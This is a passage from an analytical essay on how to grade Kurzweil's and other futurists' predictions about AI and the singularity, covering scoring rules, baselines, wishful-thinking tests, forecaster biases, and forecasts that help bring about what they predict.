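The first translation apps for phones went on sale in 2009. A prototype or a new app passes a grading rule that requires the technology to exist, but not one that requires it to be in common use. By 2019 neural networks were used throughout computing and genetic algorithms were not. Luu marked the second prediction false because it joined the two with "and". The commenter who praised Kurzweil's software predictions gave him credit for the neural networks and treated the genetic algorithms as a smaller mistake.

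| Marking rule | Translating telephones, 2009 | Neural nets and genetic algorithms, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Every part in common use by the stated year | False | False |
| Separate credit for each part in common use by then | False | Half right |
| Every part in common use within three years of the date | Arguable | False |
| The technology exists by the stated year | True | True |

Counting a prediction as correct if the technology merely exists changes both results, but it makes the second prediction worthless, because neural networks and genetic algorithms already existed when Kurzweil wrote the book. Rennie raised the same objection to Kurzweil's claim, in a February 2005 talk, that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If Kurzweil only meant that small devices would take over many of their functions, Rennie argued, this had already happened by the time of the talk, since people in the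 audience probably had smartphones in their pockets. Kurzweil also defended his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by pointing to military models. Luu replied that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999.

Splitting sentences can also give Kurzweil credit for a failed forecast. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got one mark out of two, although the second statement was true only because nobody had built the intelligent roads.

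The exact wording matters as well. According to the Wikipedia list that Luu used, Kurzweil predicted that carbon nanotube lattices would be the "dominant" material for computing in 2019. In the book, he called them only "a prevalent form". The prediction fails either way, but a strict grader who relies on someone else's summary may judge a forecaster on a claim he never made.

### Kurzweil's defence

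Kurzweil thought his critics' main mistakes were picking out his failures while ignoring his much more numerous successes, and reading his words too narrowly. When he wrote that something would be common, he did not mean everybody would have it. He also objected to judging predictions from the 1990s by the product categories of 2010.

He also argued that he had dated his predictions by decade, so a delay of a year or two should not count against him. He gave the example of his film about the singularity, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil asked whose vision of the future would then have been right. Critics had said that the machine would take centuries or would never exist, not that his date was four years too early.

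This is a reasonable defence of his general picture. If most people expect something to take a century and it arrives four years after the forecaster's date, he has understood the future better than they have. But it is a weak defence of his method, which he claimed could predict the course of computing with great precision. It also conflicts with his reason for forecasting, since he began studying trends because he believed that most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie pointed out that a company that had planned around self-driving cars or widespread speech translation in 2009 could have been in trouble.

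Exponential growth makes these disputes worse, because a short delay corresponds to a large error in quantity. Kurzweil had predicted that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil answered that IBM would switch on such a machine in 2012. He said it would be nearly eight times as fast as the record holder of late 2010. A factor of eight is three doublings, so he could describe the prediction as a few years early while his critic described it as far too high.

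Some disagreements may come from the markers rather than the rules. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that volunteers might not know about the latest products, while Kurzweil, who followed new technology closely, might think them more widespread than they were. Showing the volunteers his evidence for each prediction and asking them to mark it again would help separate these explanations, but it would not settle disputes over wording, such as whether a phone in a pocket counts as a computer embedded in clothing.

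### What to compare the scores with

A score of 24% or 42% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong called even 30% much better than chance, since most of the predictions were specific and a randomly generated prediction would almost always fail. But chance is a weak baseline, because nobody makes forecasts at random and anyone who knows that schools and cars will still exist in ten years can beat it.

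Luu graded other forecasters by the same strict standard. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% was ordinary for a futurist. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, which Luu attributed to detailed knowledge of his own field. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting cautiously against people with extravagant expectations.

Caplan's result shows that scoring forecasts on accuracy alone rewards people for predicting very little. Kurzweil's admirers therefore argue that a low score is respectable for someone who makes bold predictions. Luu answered that this would be true only if the successful predictions were bold too. Those in his list were mostly safe, such as that the number of hearing implants would keep growing and that the economy would not collapse. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy used Armstrong's surveys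 and was kinder, rating Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable successes.

Bold predictions are hard to identify in hindsight. Kurzweil's supporters often praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach worldwide networks of information. Rennie replied that since the 1980s the French had been buying train tickets and exchanging messages through Minitel, a system of terminals connected to telephone lines. Armstrong ignored originality when he marked his ten paragraphs, because he thought hindsight makes many revolutionary ideas look obvious. He was right about hindsight, but marks that ignore difficulty cannot show whether Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns helped him foresee anything that others missed.

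The fairest comparison would be with what informed people expected at the time. One commenter proposed asking non-experts which of a forecaster's new predictions they believed, then checking ten years later whether the forecaster had been more accurate. Another remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at school when it came out and noting in the margin whether he agreed with each prediction. Even a comparison like this would slightly undervalue Kurzweil, since thinking of a possibility is harder than agreeing or disagreeing with it.

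Another test would be to give half the markers the opposite of each prediction, for instance that a technology would not be widespread. If 60% accepted the original and 60% accepted the opposite, vague wording would explain some of the agreement.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided much of the trouble by setting the grading rules for his own forecasts in advance. His *Predictions scorecard* gives each prediction a date and marks it green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic, and blue if he was too optimistic. Nearly all of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 would be blue under this system.

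### Failures of 2019 that have since come true

If Kurzweil was right about what would happen and wrong only about when, many of his failed predictions should eventually come true. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, to see whether Kurzweil had been ten years early, and in 2039, to see whether he had expected everything to happen twice as fast as it did. One reader gave the first possibility a probability of 15% and the second 25%. A rising score would not be enough to vindicate Kurzweil, because most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so almost any technological optimist's score would rise.

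By 2026 the results were mixed. Kurzweil had predicted that people in 2019 would use speech and gestures instead of keyboards to deal with computers, and that this would become more and more like dealing with a human being. The second part has largely come true, as the short Turing-test trials showed, but people still use keyboards, and participants in those trials typed their questions.

By early 2025, the brain-equivalent computer Kurzweil predicted was closer but still did not exist. His prediction about neural networks came true on time, but the genetic algorithms he paired with them are still a minor technique. The virtual-reality statements that all 34 volunteers rejected remain false. People do not routinely make phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into their eyes, and no artificial environment convincingly reproduces touch.

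Kurzweil's predictions of remote teaching and meetings came true for a time in 2020. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* refused to give him credit because he had described remote learning as the norm, whereas schools had adopted it as an emergency measure. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person. Forecasts based on what computers can do will miss such preferences, even if they get the hardware trend right.

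Of Kurzweil's predictions, the medical ones seem least likely to simply come true late. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* quotes his expectation that average lifespans would exceed 100 years by 2019, when the latest American figure was 78.9. In 2001 he also predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. According to Luu, by 2016 he had moved this date to 2029, which was then thirteen years away.

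## Were the dates shaped by hope, and what can such forecasts tell us?

Many extropians hoped that superhuman machines would save them from dying of old age, and most of the dates they discussed were early enough for at least the younger extropians to benefit. Critics have long suspected that this hope produced the dates. A motive cannot make a forecast false, and hope does not change the data on computer prices. But the forecasts also relied on judgements that did not come from those data, such as Bostrom's estimate of fifteen years for neuroscience and Kurzweil's of ten for software, and hope could have influenced those judgements.

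### The religious comparison of 1998

Some of the sharpest versions of the charge came from people who took the singularity seriously. In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, the novelist David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. People had once sought it through prayer and moral discipline, he wrote, and in the twentieth century "techno-transcendentalism" had attached similar hopes to Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Brin then said that he too believed in a coming singularity, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity needed a rapid growth in wisdom to survive, which is a reason to want a singularity but not evidence that one will happen.

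The Australian writer Damien Broderick predicted the event for around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and thought it "a pity" that this was fairly close to the dates favoured by "the superstitious". He asked whether the idea was a cargo-cult delusion, and answered that science promised to deliver what religions had only preached. He had little patience with people who said that life would lose its sweetness without death, and compared them to prisoners who console themselves because they see no way to escape.

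Sandberg worried that the singularity "fits in too well" with what human minds are ready to believe. He thought the most dangerous version was that people become something completely unknowable, because it encourages people today to treat the singularity as destiny and stop asking questions, as believers do when they say "It is the Will of God". More found "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in the idea, and thought its appeal was a reason to examine it critically. Yudkowsky, who called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture", believed in minds that people could never understand, and Sullivan saw only religious faith in that belief.

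These criticisms mostly concern what people expected to follow the singularity. They do not show that anyone predicted an earlier date because they hoped to live to see it.

### Later critics and Kurzweil's reply

The comparison soon became a joke. The novelist Cory Doctorow, in the science-fiction magazine Locus (2007), called the singularity an apocalypse that ends the human race "in rapture and joy". He credited the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" to Ken MacLeod, also a novelist.

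In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) cite six works, one of them by Bostrom, that accuse Kurzweil of religious argument. Kurzweil called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." According to Fisher and Severini, the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that techno-optimism, and the transhumanism it supports, rest less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. This is a serious charge against the movement, but it gives no reason to think that the 2029 forecast is too early or too late.

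At a transhumanist conference in Chicago, Kurzweil turned the psychological argument on people who resist the idea of accelerating change. He suggested that the idea might be attacking their coping mechanisms, "so they rationalize death" (Cannon, 2007, *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil*). Each side could explain the other's opinion by its feelings about dying, but neither explanation helps to predict when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. The forecasters' ages offer a better test of whether hope shaped their dates.

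### Predicted dates and expected deaths

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in 1993 called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She compared when people expected to copy their minds into computers with when they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two dates matched for everyone she looked at. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check his account.

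Kevin Kelly, who had spoken at the Stanford symposium, repeated the exercise with a researcher's help in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He named the result after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same habit in forecasts of other technologies. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the forecaster's lifetime. He proposed a law that most favourable predictions about technology fall before this point. Only about half of those in his own collection did, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. Kelly admitted to sharing the hope. He also suggested that, apart from wishful thinking, people find it hard to imagine the world after their deaths, so they place whatever they can imagine before then.

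The table applies both versions of the claim to the main forecasters.

| Forecaster | Born | Turns 70 | Predicted date | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1944 | 2014 | 2005–2030, greater-than-human intelligence | 61–86 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2018 | 2029, human-level AI | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2018 | 2045, the singularity | 97 |
| Moravec | 1948 | 2018 | 2040, a robot with human intellectual abilities | 92 |
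| Bostrom | 1973 | 2043 | 2033, superintelligence | 60 |
| Yudkowsky | 1979 | 2049 | 2005–2030, the singularity | 26–51 |

Only the middle of Vinge's range falls close to the forecaster's seventieth birthday. Kelly's weaker version fits all the forecasters if they live to 100, but Moravec's date and both of Kurzweil's are too late if they live to 80. Kurzweil expected medicine to extend his life well beyond that. A forecaster who expects to live indefinitely can give any date and still satisfy the law. Cryonics has a similar effect, since someone who plans to be frozen after death could still hope to be revived once the machines arrive.

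Vinge and Yudkowsky gave the same range although they were born 35 years apart. If each had chosen dates that fell in his own old age, their ranges should have differed by decades. But Yudkowsky had read Vinge closely and may have adopted his dates. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of the range.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, ran a larger test. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer when several experts replied. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

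For 55 of the predictions, the two men could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of that date, so they rejected the idea that forecasters predict AI near the end of their own lives. This counts against Maes's claim but does not test Kelly's, which requires only that the predicted date fall before death. When each person is counted only once, 18 of 37 expected AI by their estimated year of death and 19 expected it later. That is about half, as in Kelly's collection, and falls short of "most".

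Comparing forecasters' ages is more revealing. A 30-year-old who wants AI to arrive by the time they are 80 can wait fifty years, while a 60-year-old with the same wish can wait only twenty. If hope shapes forecasts, older people should therefore give much shorter ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI. The negative sign is consistent with this hypothesis, but age would account for only about 0.03% of the variation.

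Hope could still have pulled everyone's dates forward equally, regardless of age, which this test would not detect. People who dread the outcome are a useful check. Joy accepted the forecasters' dates but found them frightening. Yudkowsky came to expect superintelligence to kill everyone, yet in 2021 he still thought Cotra's dates were too late. If hope alone had produced his early dates, he should have moved them later when he lost it. Fear may also bias forecasts, since people pay more attention to a danger that seems near.

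### Always twenty years away

An older joke holds that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. A date that far off lets forecasters claim to be doing important work with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire. I. J. Good's predictions fit the joke well. In 1959 he guessed about twenty years, in 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar peak. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

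Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used described how each person reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight entries. That entry seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction. He attributed the error to a misunderstanding about what his coding meant, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published the data.

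The error invalidates the claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. It does not affect the test of lifetimes or the finding that forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. The peak is also unchanged, since 34 of the 95 predictions fall between 16 and 25 years ahead however they are grouped.

A separate weakness of the comparison with failed predictions is that a collection of failures leaves out the longest forecasts. A forecast made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it looked less than 42 years ahead. The failed predictions would somewhat resemble the others even if recent forecasters had learned a great deal.

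Armstrong supplied a new count for Grace's post, with the forecasters sorted by occupation. The table shows it alongside the medians for predictions made since 2000 from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Each median is the year by which human-level AI would become more likely than not, according to half the group's forecasts.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median since 2000 |
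|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The evidence for this is weak. His percentages are consistent with groups of only 8 to 22 predictions. If so, the figure for AI researchers represents about six forecasts. Three or four would have fallen in that range anyway if those researchers had spread their forecasts for the next 75 years evenly.

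Most of the forecasters in this debate do not fit the joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted it in thirty years, and he has kept that date, which is now three years away. Bostrom chose a date 35 years away, and Moravec allowed half a century. Forecasters can also keep giving the same distance in good faith. Someone who thinks a necessary idea has the same small chance of being found each year should keep giving the same distance until someone finds it. People who forecast from the price of computers cannot use this defense, because they expect each year of cheaper hardware to bring human-level AI closer.

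### Who makes predictions, and who records them

When forecasters are grouped correctly, experts do differ from other people, and those working directly on AGI give some of the earliest dates. They may know something others don't, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how the second possibility would work. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge and partly on general optimism, and optimists are more likely to enter the field. The field's average forecast will therefore be earlier than that of equally well-informed people in general, even if nobody in it is dishonest or afraid of death.

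AI Impacts thought the bias might account for roughly two decades of difference between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between those of AI researchers and everyone else. These figures are upper limits, because they treat the whole gap between groups as bias. They come from 13 statements by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, six by futurists and six by others.

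A prediction also enters the record only if someone makes it and someone else notices it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, so a researcher collecting predictions will record theirs and miss the later ones. The original collection included the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil as a forecast by Kurzweil but omitted Kapor's opposite view. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimated that such effects bring the median predicted date forward by less than ten years.

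Forecasters also select the trends they extrapolate. In 1998 Chislenko recalled that people had plotted population growth until it slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. They then plotted expansion into space, but turned to computers before that curve flattened. He suspected that a quantity attracts most attention just before it peaks. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the growth of coal extraction. Adams later applied it to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Growth in computing has held up much better than Chislenko feared, but his warning still applies to forecasters who choose a trend because it is steep.

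Surveys reduce some of these problems, because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, so a change of wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than optimism plausibly could.

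Consulting people outside the field helps too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares specialists with people who have good general forecasting records. In 2026 the specialists' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, and the other group's was 2047. The dates are so close that the forecasts of the specialists on this panel do not seem to come from unusual enthusiasm. Discounting insiders completely would also be a mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers people at AI companies too optimistic but notes that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

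### Whether old hype should count against new forecasts

Skeptics often say that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, so people should discount their current promises. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser examined this argument for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their sources.

He found one period of great optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973, though some of the best-known quotations from it are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and the article contained many other errors. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in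 jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

Readers remember the boldest statements of the period, which makes the field look more foolish than it was. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within twenty years, and 42% said it would take more than fifty.

The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems for business. The researchers who collected the predictions found only three published dates for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three came from extrapolating computing power, and Muehlhauser saw little connection with the excitement over expert systems. Moravec was therefore making a different argument rather than repeating his colleagues' promises, at a time when most of them had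 stopped giving dates.

This weakens the case for discounting later forecasts because of earlier hype, but it does not make them reliable. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right. A doctor may see hundreds of similar patients, whereas someone who predicts human-level AI may wait thirty years for a single result. Forecasters can partly overcome this by breaking the question into pieces and making shorter-term predictions, as Moravec and Kurzweil did for computing power but not for how long the software would take.

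Muehlhauser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collected predictions, because so many came from the same few circles. Of the 65 he sorted, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 23 from interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012, and 18 from a close group of 1990s futurists. These futurists argued on the extropians list and its offshoots or kept in regular touch with people who did.

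### From the mailing list to the institutes

The same circle went on to shape research on AI, and Yudkowsky is the clearest example. He wrote in 1998 that when he read Vinge's novella *True Names*, he "learned how I would be spending the rest of my life". His Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, created the website Less Wrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and commissioned the collection of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. So people from the forecasters' own institutions did much of the testing of whether the forecasts were wishful. This is less worrying because they were open with the data.

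Fisher and Severini credit Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a huge influence on elite opinion about the dangers of AI. They also think the singularity movement profoundly affected how technical experts imagine AGI, even after its vocabulary went out of fashion. That effect is harder to establish than one person's account of his own career. An admirer writing in Mindplex makes the narrower claim that the extropians list was the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. Kruel interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but taking part in a transhumanist's interview series does not show that Legg got his expectations from transhumanists.

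The forecasters' influence on one another's dates is easier to trace, since Bostrom and Vinge both relied in part on Moravec's view of the hardware. When forecasters learn from one another like this, five similar dates may contain little more information than one.

### Grading a forecast that recruits its builders

Some of these predictions were also invitations to help make them come true. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish a forecast of when something will happen from a plan, which predicts that people will succeed if they go about it in a certain way. Yudkowsky was explicit that he was offering a plan when he wrote in 1998, "The Singularity is when we make it."

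Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superhuman intelligence would be so great that competitors would not stop trying to build it. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to achieve it first. A company that expects AGI in ten years has a reason to spend heavily now, and the spending may bring AGI closer. Sandberg observed in 1998 that the chip industry's own expectations similarly helped to drive Moore's law.

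Such a forecast can still be checked. If a machine passes the agreed test by 2029, Kurzweil will win his bet, whether or not its engineers had read his predictions. It is harder to tell whether the forecast came true because his theory was right. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. They thought Moore's law would have survived most changes, provided there was still a market economy and no great catastrophe. The falling price of graphics cards meets this standard fairly easily, since people who had never heard of the singularity bought them to play games.

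Forecasts like Moravec's may have encouraged the recent growth in spending on AI. Moravec had not expected anyone to buy enormous machines for AI, as companies now do. If belief in such forecasts helped persuade investors, the forecasters contributed to a change their calculations had left out. If human-level AI then arrived early, that would be partly their doing, and poor evidence that the date could have been predicted from a graph.

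Belief in a forecast can also delay the event it predicts. Mindplex reports that in the 2026 debate among former extropians, Yudkowsky called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. If governments accepted even a mild version because they found the forecasts convincing, human-level AI could arrive later than predicted for reasons unrelated to computers or software. Forecasters can allow for this by stating what has to continue for their dates to hold. Fisher and Severini note that Bostrom did so in 2009, when he made his expectation of a "posthumanity" conditional on continued technological development and on superintelligence being possible.
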